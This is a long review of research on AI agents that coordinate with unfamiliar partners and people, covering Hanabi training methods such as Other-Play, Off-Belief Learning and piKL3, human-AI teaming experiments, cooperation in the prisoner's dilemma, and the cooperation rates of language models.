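Anna adds up the four pieces of advice: 1 + 6 + 3 + 4 = 14. She divides by 8 and keeps the remainder, 6. Hint number 6 is a colour hint to Dev, and any colour will do, so she tells him which of his cards are green.

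Ben can see the hands of Carla, Dev and Ella, so he can work out Anna's advice to them. Their numbers add up to 13, which leaves a remainder of 5. The total for all four players has to leave 6, so Ben's own number must be 1, and he plays his second card. Carla adds up the numbers for Ben, Dev and Ella and gets 8, which leaves 0, so her own number must be 6 and she knows to discard her third card. Dev and Ella find their numbers in the same way.

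With one hint, the player has now instructed four teammates, though the hint mentioned only one of them. This works because each teammate is missing only one of the four numbers. WTFWThat uses a similar code to tell players what their cards are instead of what to do with them. Bard and colleagues consider that version impractical for people because it requires so much bookkeeping, but it raises the average score from 22.56 to 24.89.

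Ben can decode Anna's hint by arithmetic if he knows what she can see and which code she is using. He doesn't need to consider why she chose Dev or what she was hoping for. So even a near-perfect score with copies isn't evidence of theory of mind.

The code is much less useful in the two-player game, where WTFWThat averages only 19.45, probably because each hint can advise only one teammate. The code is also useless with a partner who doesn't know it. A stranger in Ben's seat would hear Anna tell Dev about his green cards and would not know to play his own second card.

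### What happened when the partners changed

Bard and colleagues then paired the learned agents with each other, using the ten best ACHA agents from separate two-player training runs and the best Rainbow agent. They averaged each possible pair's score over 1,000 games. Agents paired with copies of themselves averaged 20 points or more. Their scores dropped sharply with other partners, and some agents averaged almost zero with all the others. The results were similar in a four-player version, where one agent joined three copies of another.

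The zero for losing all three lives makes these averages look especially low, but the agents really did misunderstand each other.

The hand-written programs don't seem to have been any more adaptable. SmartBot works out what its own cards might be by assuming that its teammates play exactly as it does. When Bard and colleagues paired it with ACHA agents, the agents' moves broke SmartBot's assumptions so badly that it crashed. After some simple fixes, the teams scored zero.

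Rainbow was unusual in that separate training runs produced nearly the same policy. Its agents mostly hinted at ranks, typically to signal that the teammate's newest card was playable. Two Rainbow agents from different runs would therefore probably interpret each other's hints correctly, although Bard and colleagues included only one in their test. They suspect the runs were so similar partly because Rainbow remembers only the last move, which leaves it few conventions to choose from. So if agents from separate runs of one method play well together, this may show only that the method keeps producing the same policy.

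### Better play with copies

The best two-player learner in 2019 was BAD, the Bayesian Action Decoder, which averaged 23.92 points and got a perfect score in 58.6% of its games. BAD agents estimate what the cards might be, using only information that both players have. After every move, they update these estimates according to how likely the player was to make that move in each possible situation. For example, suppose a card is equally likely to be any of five cards, and the player's policy would produce a particular hint for only two of them. After that hint, the agents rule out the other three cards and give each of the remaining two a probability of one half.

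Random exploration makes these inferences less reliable, because a teammate can't tell whether a hint was deliberate. BAD agents avoid this by trying out complete policies that always choose the same move in the same situation. Bard and colleagues saw BAD's success as a sign that tracking beliefs explicitly helps. They claimed no more than that, since researchers had tested BAD only in two-player Hanabi and one small artificial game.

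The Simplified Action Decoder, or SAD, is an easier way of dealing with random moves. During training, an agent shows its teammate both the move it made and the move it rated best, so the teammate can learn what deliberate hints mean even while the agent is exploring. After training, the agent always makes the move it rates best, so it no longer needs to show both. When Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, retrained SAD agents for the two-player game, the agents averaged 23.97 when paired with copies of themselves.

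Agents can also improve by looking ahead during the game. FireFlower considers each of its possible moves and its partner's likely replies, then chooses the move that leads to the best expected position. Bouzy combined look-ahead with the hat code and reported an average score of 24.92 in the five-player game, though he allowed hints that matched no cards, which the rules forbid.

The programmer James Goodman's entry to the 2018 Hanabi competition generated many hands it might be holding and simulated how the game could continue. It averaged 20.57 points when playing with copies of itself, across games of two to five players, and won that part of the competition. It also won the part with unfamiliar teammates, where it estimated which of several known policies each teammate was following. The result is encouraging, but only five agents took part, and two of those were sample agents. Bard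 and colleagues point out that it is unclear how the program would do with teammates whose rules it didn't already know.

All of these methods depend on predicting the partner's actions accurately. An agent paired with a copy of itself can assume that its partner chooses actions the same way it does.

### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues use a game with ten levers to explain the difficulty of playing with strangers. Two players who can't communicate each choose a lever. If they choose the same one, they get its points, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point, and the tenth is worth 0.9.

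Self-play agents learn to choose one of the nine levers that pay 1 point, because a pair of copies can always agree on it. Nothing distinguishes these levers from each other, so agents from separate training runs will usually settle on different ones. They match only one time in nine, for an average of about 0.11 points. If both players instead choose the lever that pays 0.9, they match every time and get 0.9 points. Self-play would never choose this lever, even though it is the only one that both players can pick out without agreeing on anything beforehand.

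Other-Play is a training method that leads agents to this choice. Write J(π₁, π₂) for the average score when the two players follow policies π₁ and π₂. Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play looks for the highest average of

J(π₁, φ(π₂)),

where φ is a randomly chosen relabelling that leaves the game essentially unchanged. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine levers that pay 1 point. An agent that always chooses the third lever now finds that its training partner's "third lever" is usually a different one, so it learns to prefer the lever that pays 0.9.

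Hu and colleagues shuffled Hanabi's five colours, which can be done in 120 ways. At the start of each training game, each agent got its own shuffle, so a card that looked red to one player might look blue to the other. The shuffle applied to everything the agent saw and did, so the rules still worked normally.

Other-Play removes private codes that depend on particular colours. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives an example in which self-play agents learn that a hint about blue cards means "play your first card from the left". Under Other-Play, the partner may see this as a hint about yellow cards, so the code fails and the agents stop using it. A convention such as "the card I point to is playable" still works because it treats all colours the same.

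Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, with three training runs for each of four neural network designs. They also trained some agents to predict whether each of their cards was playable, safe to discard or unknown. The table shows average scores in the two-player game.

| Training method | With copies | With the other agents trained by this method |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
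| SAD and Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD, card prediction and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Agents trained with the four methods score almost the same when paired with copies of themselves, but their scores with strangers differ by almost 20 points. Hu and colleagues found that one ordinary SAD agent hinted at a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", while its partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card". The card-prediction task alone helped a great deal, apparently because it encouraged agents to rely on the literal meaning of hints.

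The average scores with strangers depend heavily on which agents are included. Removing the worst of the 12 agents raised the score for SAD with card prediction from 17.65 to 21.09. Hu and colleagues also report that a published agent trained by self-play averaged 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in their random starting point. The partners in the table also differed in network design, which seems to have made them harder to play with. With Other-Play, agents with the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly, but agents with more complicated ones still developed different strategies.

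### When several policies are equally good

Hu and colleagues argue that two designers who can't consult each other should both use Other-Play, because if one does, the other can't do better with any other method. But this assumes that Other-Play leads both designers to the same policy, or to versions that differ only in their labels. That may not hold when several quite different policies are equally good.

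For example, suppose there are only two levers, each worth 1 point, and the players choose twice. Nothing distinguishes the levers, so the players have a 50% chance of matching in the first round. Each then sees what the other chose. If they matched, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching. If they didn't, the best they can do is choose at random again.

Both rules treat the two levers alike, so shuffling the labels doesn't favour either rule. Two players who repeat after a match average 1.25 points, and so do two who switch. But when a repeater is paired with a switcher, they never match in the second round if they matched in the first, so they average only 0.75.

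Johannes Treutlein and colleagues raised this objection in 2021. They argued that researchers had never defined the problem of zero-shot coordination precisely, and that under a precise definition Other-Play was not an optimal solution, because it doesn't specify how to choose between equally good policies. They added a tie-breaking rule for all the designers to use, but recognised that zero-shot coordination is meant to work without arbitrary rules of this kind. In the lever game, most people would probably repeat a choice that had just worked, but the payoffs don't favour doing so.

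The problem also occurs outside artificial examples. One of Hu and colleagues' Other-Play agents used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This convention is the same for every colour, so shuffling the colours can't prevent it, but a new partner would have no reason to guess it.

Other-Play also works well only if the partner uses it. In the game with ten levers, an Other-Play agent paired with a self-play agent gets nothing, because the self-play agent has settled on one of the nine levers that pay 1 point and the Other-Play agent chooses the tenth. An agent that chose randomly among the nine levers would match the self-play agent one time in nine.

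### Off-Belief Learning

Other-Play still allows any convention that treats the colours alike. Off-Belief Learning, introduced in 2021, restricts conventions much further by controlling what agents can infer from each other's moves. *The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the method builds a series of policies, each based on the one before. An agent at any level chooses the best move assuming that all earlier moves came from the policy one level below and that all later moves will come from its own level.

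If the lowest policy moves at random, an agent at the first level treats any hint it has received as random and learns only the hint's literal content. If Ben learns that one of his cards is red, and he can't see any other red cards, the chance that it is a 1 is 30%, because three of the ten red cards are 1s. He won't risk a life on those odds. But he will play a card once he can tell from hints that it must be playable, so agents at this level learn to give each other useful facts.

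An agent at the second level assumes that earlier hints came from a first-level agent, which chooses hints to help its partner identify playable cards. At this level, Ben can infer that the red card is more likely to be playable than the literal hint suggests. Higher levels can build further inferences on these.

In self-play, the meaning of a hint depends on the players' policy, and the policy depends on what hints mean, so agents can end up with almost any code for hints. Off-Belief Learning avoids this circularity by training policies in levels, each of which takes the meanings of hints from the level below. Each level has only one solution for a given starting policy, so separate training runs should produce compatible agents.

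Ruhdorfer and colleagues say that Hanabi agents score almost perfectly with partners from other training runs when trained with Off-Belief Learning, Other-Play, or High-Entropy IPPO, a 2026 method that encourages agents to keep their choices varied during training. That is generous for Other-Play, at least in Hu and colleagues' own experiments, where its best version averaged 22.07.

Hu and colleagues had earlier tried a similar idea, k-level reasoning, without success. It starts from a very simple policy, and each level learns the best reply to the level below. They concluded that they should have expected it to fail, because it can't solve the lever game. If the lowest level chooses levers at random, the best reply is any lever that scores 1 point, and separate learners will choose different ones.

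K-level reasoning can still work in Hanabi. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, got results competitive with other methods by training all the levels at the same time. Unlike Other-Play, their approach also doesn't need to know which relabellings leave the game unchanged, which is computationally hard to work out in complicated games.

These successes mostly involve a limited kind of stranger. Ruhdorfer and colleagues note that researchers usually test agents produced by the same program from different random starting points. This is a reasonable test of whether a method produces compatible agents, but it gives little evidence of how well they play with partners designed by somebody else. According to *Towards Few-shot Coordination* (2023), agents trained for zero-shot coordination have had limited success in ad hoc teamwork, where partners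 can be of any kind.

### An agent that reads the game as text

In *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of partners and varied the number of players. Most learned Hanabi agents can play only with the number of players they trained for. They receive the state of the game as a long string of ones and zeros, which changes completely when there are more players, and they choose from a fixed list of moves. A two-player game has 20 possible moves: five plays, five discards and ten hints. A five-player game has 48, because players hold four cards and can give ten different hints to each of four teammates.

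The researchers' agent, R3D2, reads a written description of the game instead. A small language model, TinyBERT, converts the description and each possible move into separate lists of numbers. R3D2 combines the description's list with each move's list to estimate how many points that move will lead to. It can do this for any number of possible moves, so the same agent can play games with two to five players.

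R3D2 learns by ordinary self-play, without Other-Play or Off-Belief Learning. Even so, in the two-player game, R3D2 agents from separate training runs scored about as well together as they did with copies of themselves. Sudhakar and colleagues suggest this is because two games that differ only in their colours look almost the same when written out, so the agent can learn to treat the colours alike without anyone shuffling them.

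When the researchers gave the written description to an older type of agent with a fixed list of moves, it played better with strangers than before, but not as well as R3D2.

In games with three to five players, R3D2 agents stayed above 15 points with partners from other runs, but their scores fell as the number of players rose. A conventional self-play agent and an Other-Play agent scored higher with copies in these games but did badly with strangers. The near-perfect results that Ruhdorfer and colleagues mention therefore don't extend to every version of Hanabi.

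Sudhakar and colleagues also trained one version of R3D2 on games with two, three, four and five players, using no more training in total than the specialised versions had. It performed about as well as the specialised versions and could play alongside them. The specialised versions could also join games of sizes they hadn't trained on. For example, an agent trained only on two-player games could join a five-player game.

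The most demanding test paired R3D2 with agents trained by other methods in the two-player game. Off-Belief Learning agents played better with R3D2 than with agents from any other unfamiliar method. R3D2 also did better than Off-Belief Learning when paired with conventional self-play or Other-Play agents. The version of R3D2 trained on games with different numbers of players generally did better with agents from unfamiliar methods than the version trained only on two-player games.

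Sudhakar and colleagues plausibly conclude that R3D2 has learned a more flexible way of playing, but it may simply have learned conventions that happen to resemble those of its partners. All the agents in the comparison used the same underlying learning algorithm, and each method had only three training runs. The Other-Play agents also did worse with each other than with copies of themselves, which surprised the researchers because Other-Play is supposed to prevent this. They suspect that some of the agents hadn't learned to treat the colours alike.

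### The same methods in other games

If these methods produce a general ability to coordinate with strangers, they should also work in other games. Ruhdorfer and colleagues tested this with Yōkai, a card game in which two to four players sort face-down cards into groups of the same colour. They used the full game, which has 16 cards in four colours, and a smaller version with nine cards in three colours.

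On each turn, a player secretly looks at two cards and moves one of them. The player then either turns over a hint card or places a face-up hint card on a colour card. A hint card shows one or more colours, which suggest the colour of the card underneath. Players can't otherwise communicate, so they have to learn from each other's moves. For instance, if your partner looks at two cards and puts them together, they are probably the same colour. If you know that one is blue, you can infer that the other is too.

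Players can end the game whenever they think the cards are in the right groups. Each hint card still face down then earns 5 points, while each one placed correctly earns 1, so players have a strong incentive to stop early. But if some cards are in the wrong group when they stop, they lose the game and all of those points.

Ruhdorfer and colleagues trained agents to play Yōkai for a billion steps, with 12 training runs for each set-up. The agents could learn to play well with copies of themselves. But even when trained with Other-Play, Off-Belief Learning or High-Entropy IPPO, they did worse with partners from other runs. With those partners, they were also worse at judging when to stop playing, and their internal estimates of the hidden cards were less accurate. The methods that did best in Hanabi did not do best in Yōkai.

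Several features of Hanabi seem to make it easier for these methods. For example, Other-Play can prevent most private codes in Hanabi just by shuffling the colours. In Yōkai, agents can also develop codes based on position, such as always collecting the blue cards in one corner. The researchers therefore shuffled the colours and rotated the board, but some arbitrary conventions remained.

Off-Belief Learning has different difficulties in Yōkai. In Hanabi, hints are always true, so an agent that ignores its partner's intentions can still rely on what a hint says. But in Yōkai, a player may place a hint card on a card of a different colour. Training also takes more computation, because the method has to simulate the game until the same player acts again. This takes two steps in two-player Hanabi and eight in two-player Yōkai.

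As far as Ruhdorfer and colleagues know, nobody had used Off-Belief Learning outside Hanabi before, so a better adaptation might close some of the gap. The results are still a good reason not to treat a high score with strangers in Hanabi as evidence of a general skill. The methods needed new knowledge about each game, and a researcher who chose a method by its Hanabi score would have chosen the wrong one for Yōkai.

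Researchers have had a similar problem with Overcooked, a video game in which players prepare meals together in a kitchen. *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2024) points out that much of the earlier work trained and tested agents in the same kitchen. An agent could therefore do well by learning that kitchen, and the test wouldn't show whether it could work with somebody in a different one. The paper's benchmark changes both the partner and the kitchen.

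Training on a wider range of tasks may help agents cooperate with strangers. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, observe that agents trained to cooperate on one task don't transfer that ability to new tasks, even very similar ones. They instead trained agents with a single partner in many different environments, and the agents learned skills they could use with new partners on new problems. Similarly, practice with different numbers of players seemed to make R3D2 better at playing with unfamiliar kinds of agent.

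## People as partners

An agent that plays Hanabi well with unfamiliar programs may still play badly with people. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) collects published scores for the two-player game. One version of SAD averaged 21.1 points with separately trained agents and 9.2 with people, while Other-Play averaged 22.5 and 15.8. A hand-written program called Intentional AI scored higher with people (15.0) than with copies of itself (12.6). Its rules come from the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, such as being relevant and informative, which people expect each other to follow. Researchers measured these scores under different conditions, so small gaps between them mean little.

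People are a stricter test than partners trained by the agent's own method, because nobody designed them to suit the agent. They bring conventions from other games, make mistakes, change how they play as they go, and sometimes lose patience. They are also used to more preparation than zero-shot coordination allows. Siu and colleagues point out that human players often agree on conventions before a game and discuss it afterwards.

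Experiments with people are also slow and hard to repeat. Each of Siu and colleagues' participants took one and a half to two and a half hours to play a handful of games. In the Other-Play experiment with people, each person played only one game with each agent, and all the games used just two shuffles of the deck. A second team that recruits different players may get quite different scores from the same agent. Using records of online games avoids the work of running new sessions, but these records are biased because, as Bard and colleagues noticed, people often abandon a game once they can no longer get a perfect score.

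### Similar scores, different opinions

Siu and colleagues compared Other-Play with SmartBot, the hand-written program that scored best with copies of itself. They expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to prefer it, because its designers had built it to play with unfamiliar partners.

Each of the 29 participants played three games with one agent and three with the other. The researchers varied the order and didn't reveal which agent was which. After each game, participants rated statements such as "I understand the agent's intentions" on a seven-point scale. At the end, they compared the two agents directly.

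The researchers found no significant difference in score between the two agents. But participants preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, understood it better and thought it was the better Hanabi player. The only measure that didn't favour SmartBot was mental workload. Some participants found Other-Play undemanding because they had given up on working with it. After the agent ignored several hints, one complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

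Even people who did very well with Other-Play disliked it. Three participants reached 24 points, the highest score anyone got with it, and all three stated the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot.

Participants' ratings of how well the team was playing rose with the score, but the correlation was only about 0.28, so the score accounted for less than 8% of the variation in those ratings. Their ratings of the agent's play did not correlate significantly with the score.

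The 19 participants who considered themselves experienced players gave Other-Play much lower ratings than the ten novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which they can't do with a partner whose moves follow unfamiliar conventions.

The result shows that a team's score can be a poor guide to whether people want to keep playing with an agent. With so few participants, the similar scores don't prove that the agents are equally good partners. The experiment also compared only two agents, so it can't show that people prefer hand-written programs in general.

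A larger experiment, with 241 people, had a similar result. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) compares people's opinions of AI agents with measurements of how the agents play among themselves. It reports that several measures, including how varied an agent's actions were and how well it teamed up with other agents, predicted those opinions better than the human-AI team's final score did.

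Researchers are also trying to measure opinions more consistently. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops questionnaires about how cooperative a partner seems. In its study, 94 people played two games of Hanabi with another person, two with a hand-written agent and two with a learned one.

### Learning from records of human play

Training an agent on human games can make it easier for people to understand. The simplest method is imitation, in which a neural network learns to predict the move a person would make. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), Hu, Wu and colleagues trained such a model on about 235,000 two-player games from the website BoardGameArena. It correctly predicted 64% of moves in games it hadn't seen, and averaged 19.72 points when playing with a copy of itself.

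Researchers often train an agent by having it play repeatedly with a model that imitates people, so that it learns the best response to that model. But the model may react oddly to moves that people rarely make, and the agent can learn to exploit those reactions. It then does well with the model but confuses real people.

Hu and colleagues designed an agent called piKL3 to avoid this. For each possible move *a*, it calculates a weight:

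h(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ).

Here h(a) is the probability of the move under a human-like policy, and Q(a) is the score the agent expects after looking ahead. A large value of the constant λ keeps the agent close to human habits, while a small one lets it depart from them for a modest gain. For example, suppose people would give a hint 80% of the time and play a card 20% of the time, but playing the card is worth one more point on average. With λ at 2, the hint has the greater weight, 0.80 to 0.33. With λ at 0.5, playing the card has the greater weight, 1.48 to 0.80.

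The researchers used this idea in three steps:

1. They generated 250,000 new games with several values of λ and trained a better model of human play on them. The smaller values produced stronger players, so the model covered a range of skill.
2. They trained an agent to play well with this model, with a small penalty for moves that people would be unlikely to make.
3. During real games, the agent looked ahead before each move, mainly to avoid disastrous mistakes in situations that it hadn't met in training.

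The first step alone took 500 graphics chips 42 hours.

Hu and colleagues then recruited 56 testers through social media, Hanabi forums and advertisements. Each tester played one game with piKL3, one with an ordinary best response to the imitation model, and one with a human expert who had played for more than 500 hours. The software gave everyone random usernames, switched off chat and delayed the agents' moves so testers couldn't easily tell who was human. Teams that lost all three lives scored zero.

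| Testers, by their own description | With a human expert | With the ordinary best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
| Newcomers (2) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| Intermediate players (23) | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

Both agents outscored the human experts overall, but the margins of error are wide. piKL3's lead of 2.64 points is only about 1.4 times its standard error, assuming the two sets of games are independent. The overall result also depends on the mix of testers. Human experts did far better than either agent when their partner was another expert, but only a quarter of the testers were experts. If more than about 56% had been experts and each group's averages had stayed the same, the human experts would have outscored piKL3.

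Hu and colleagues also caution that advanced players don't often choose the standard two-player game, and that many of them play mostly with people they know. They add that the agents learned from games on BoardGameArena, whose players are more like the varied group of testers, while experts tend to play on other sites. The experiment therefore suggests that expertise developed with regular partners transfers poorly to games with beginners, and that an agent trained on ordinary players' games can have an advantage in those games. It doesn't show that the agents are better at Hanabi than experts.

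The test with strangers didn't show a clear difference between piKL3 and the simpler agent, an ordinary best response, so the researchers ran a second experiment in which experts played up to 20 games, alternating between the two. The experts knew which agent they were playing with and earned $0.60 for every point. They averaged 22.23 points with piKL3 and got perfect scores in 32% of games, compared with 21.21 points and 23% with the ordinary best response. Neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers couldn't afford enough games to find out which of piKL3's three steps mattered.

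### Programs that stand in for people

Researchers can't easily compare their results if every new agent needs its own human experiment. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) offer four "human proxies" that any researcher can use in place of people to test an agent. Two are for the two-player game and two are for the three-player game.

They built the proxies from 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games on hanab.live. They first trained imitation models, which were fragile. In the three-player game, teams of copies of one model scored zero in about 71% of games. They then improved the models by self-play, with a penalty for drifting from the imitation policy. This cut the share of zeros to 0.27%.

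By the researchers' measurements, the proxies still play much as people do. In the two-player game, they pick the same move as the human player 63% of the time, only slightly less often than the imitation models. The human move is among their four most likely choices 95% of the time. They also give hints roughly as often as people do and know roughly as much about the cards they play.

Dizdarević and colleagues released only 3,079 of the games to encourage methods that can learn from a few games, since developers in many real applications won't have a hundred thousand records of people doing the task. They also kept the proxies on their own server, where each registered entry gets a single run of 1,000 games, so that entrants couldn't practise with the proxies to learn their quirks.

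An optional second task is to predict human moves in unseen games. The prediction error in the table is lower when an agent assigns higher probability to the moves people made.

| Two-player agent | Average score with proxies | Median score | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning | 21.04 | 22 | 1.33 |
| Best response to an imitation model | 19.41 | 20 | 10.82 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 | 7.81 |
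| Imitation improved by self-play | 12.76 | 15 | 0.96 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 14 | 12.60 |
| Imitation alone | 2.12 | 0 | 0.86 |

Off-Belief Learning ranked first without using any human games. Other-Play's average is well below its median, which suggests that it usually coordinated reasonably well but sometimes lost all its lives. The language model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 9.91 points when its instructions included the players' conventions, though it played only 100 games. Its 14.62 in the three-player game was the highest score among the entries, but the researchers had no Off-Belief Learning agent for that game.

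The agent that predicted human moves best was the worst partner. An agent that only imitates people learns what they usually do, but one mistake can put it in a situation that rarely came up in the human games. The agent that played the best response to an imitation model predicted human moves very badly but was the second-best partner. An agent needs to know how its partner will react, but it doesn't have to play the same way.

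When the researchers trained a best response using their whole collection of games, it averaged 22.59 points instead of 19.41, nearly matching the 22.76 that the proxies averaged with each other. Some of that gain may be specific to the proxies, because the agent and the proxies learned from the same games.

The main gap in the evidence is that Dizdarević and colleagues haven't yet tested the proxies with real people. They say the ultimate check would be for people to play with the proxies and compare the experience to playing with other people. Until someone does this, a high score shows only that an agent can play with a program that resembles people in certain measurable ways.

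The proxies also represent a particular kind of player, because all the hanab.live games follow the H-Group conventions, a large collection of techniques that players on the site learn and combine. The released two-player games averaged 23.37 points, and none scored below 13, whereas the BoardGameArena games that Hu and colleagues used averaged 15.88. An agent that does well with the proxies may therefore struggle with beginners, as human experts did.

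A proxy can react to surprising moves within a game because it takes the whole history into account. But unlike people, it doesn't learn from one game to the next. Siu and colleagues found that scores rose significantly between participants' first and second sets of games. Proxies also can't report feeling ignored, so they could not have revealed how much people disliked Other-Play.

### Talking to a machine in the prisoner's dilemma

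In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, people may not trust a machine to cooperate in the next round. In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) looked for an algorithm that could build this trust. They compared 25 algorithms in repeated games with two players and two moves. S++ performed best overall, and it quickly learned to cooperate with copies of itself.

S++ starts with 13 simple strategies. Some follow a particular plan for sharing the gains, and some also punish a partner who departs from the plan. The algorithm sets a target payoff and chooses among the strategies that might reach it. It follows one of these for several rounds and then moves the target towards the payoff it received. If the target was 3 points a round and the strategy earned only 1, the target falls and other strategies become acceptable.

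S++ did much worse with people. In four games of at least 50 rounds, it and its human partners reached the mutually cooperative outcome in fewer than 30% of rounds. People also failed to cooperate consistently with each other.

The researchers then let players send messages from a fixed list before each round (cheap talk). The new version of the algorithm, S#, could describe the strategy it was following and took its partner's proposals into account when choosing one.

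In the final experiment, 66 people played the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and a game about taking turns, without knowing whether their partner was human. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and the algorithm S#. Many participants couldn't tell S# from a person, even though it sent more threats, more expressions of hatred and less praise than people did.

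Two copies of S# cooperated more than any pair that included a person. Crandall and colleagues trace this to two human habits. People often stopped cooperating after cooperation was established, which nearly always lost them points, and many didn't do what they had said they would. The researchers estimate that without these habits, pairs of people would have done almost as well as pairs of S#, assuming nothing else about their play changed.

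S#'s success with people depends heavily on the messages. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, a follow-up, notes that S# often fails to establish cooperation with people when it can't talk to them. Experiments without cheap talk, including those with Hanabi, may therefore underestimate how well people and machines can cooperate when they are free to talk.

### When people know that their partner is a machine

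Crandall and colleagues hid their players' identities, but in *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) told people whether they were playing with a person or an AI agent. People expected the AI agents to be as cooperative as humans, but cooperated less with the agents than with humans. They felt guilty about exploiting another person but not about exploiting a machine.

In the American prisoner's dilemma experiment, 49% of people cooperated with a human and 36% with an AI agent. The difference was significant on a one-sided test, which checks only for a difference in the direction the researchers had predicted. It would have narrowly missed the usual threshold on a two-sided test.

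The related Trust game gives much stronger evidence. The first player can end the game at once, leaving each player with 30 points, or trust the second player to choose how it ends. The second player can then give both players 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. Among Americans playing second, 75% chose 70 points each when a human had trusted them, but only 34% did when an AI agent had. Fear of being exploited can't explain this gap, because the first player had already cooperated.

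*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) repeated both experiments with 600 people in Japan. In the prisoner's dilemma, 41% cooperated with humans and 42% with AI agents. In the Trust game, 66% of second players returned a human's trust and 56% returned an AI agent's. Japanese participants who exploited an AI agent rated their guilt at 2.5 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 for Americans who did the same.

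The researchers' conclusion that the American pattern is absent in Japan is a little too strong. In the Trust game, the Japanese gap was in the same direction as the American one but too small to be statistically significant with that number of people, though the two countries did differ significantly. In the prisoner's dilemma, among participants who expected cooperation, the researchers found no significant difference between the countries in how much less people cooperated with machines. The Japanese data also date from the summer of 2021, before most people had used a chatbot based on a large language model.

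Other experiments also found that people treat machines less generously. *The art of compensation* cites a review of more than 90 experiments, which concluded that people behave more selfishly towards computer players and try to exploit them. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* found that people made decisions that lowered payoffs when they knew their partner was an AI system. This happened in all five games studied, which included a game of pure coordination as well as games about trust and cooperation.

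These results don't necessarily conflict with the success of S#. Karpus and colleagues' participants played a single round, so an AI agent had no chance to retaliate. S# played many rounds and could punish defection. But its human partners didn't know what they were playing with, and they might have cooperated less if they had known.

### What makes a good partner

In Hanabi, people disliked a machine because they couldn't work out what it was doing. In the Trust game, Americans knew the machine had cooperated and took advantage of it anyway. Hanabi experiments could not have revealed this willingness to exploit machines.

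Whether being easy to understand helps an agent therefore depends on the game. A Hanabi agent whose intentions are clear is easier to play with. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that clearly intends to cooperate risks being exploited. In the repeated game, it must also show that it will respond to defection, as S# did by combining promises with threats.

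## Language models as players

A large language model can play the prisoner's dilemma or Hanabi without any training in either. A program sends it a text prompt containing the rules, the moves so far and a request for the next move. The program then looks for a legal move in the reply and passes it to the game. On the next turn, it sends a new prompt that includes the latest round.

When Leibo and colleagues trained their agents, the rewards changed the agents' policies. For a language model, the points it scores are usually just numbers in a prompt. A successful defection may affect the model's later moves in the same game, because it appears in the history, but it won't make the model more likely to defect in the next game. The model's tendencies come from the text it learned from and any further training by its developer.

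The text used to train language models covers both games extensively. Textbooks explain why defection dominates and why selfish players should defect in a final round, and Hanabi players publish guides to their conventions. So when a model defects in the last round, it may have inferred that nobody can retaliate, or it may be repeating an argument from its training text.

The wording of the prompt also matters, because the model responds to the whole prompt. Two researchers who describe the same payoffs differently may be testing different policies.

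### Cooperation rates in 25 models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The prompts, which followed a design by Akata and colleagues (2025), described the payoffs in sentences and labelled the moves with neutral letters such as J and F. The letter that meant "cooperate" varied at random. The prompts also stated the number of rounds, usually ten.

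The models' cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows some of the results as percentages of rounds.

| Model | Games | Cooperation overall | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected | In the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72 | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 69.0 | 88.7 | 8.8 | 32.2 |
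| Gemini 3 Pro | 61 | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 68 | 53.7 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56 | 35.7 | 62.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 616 | 8.3 | 12.5 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 378 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

These percentages combine ten games, only four of which are versions of the prisoner's dilemma. In one of the other six, players decide whether to visit a bar that is pleasant only when it isn't crowded, and it isn't obvious which choice is cooperative. One of the prisoner's dilemmas is also a doubtful measure of cooperation, because its temptation payoff of 7 is high enough that two players do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating.

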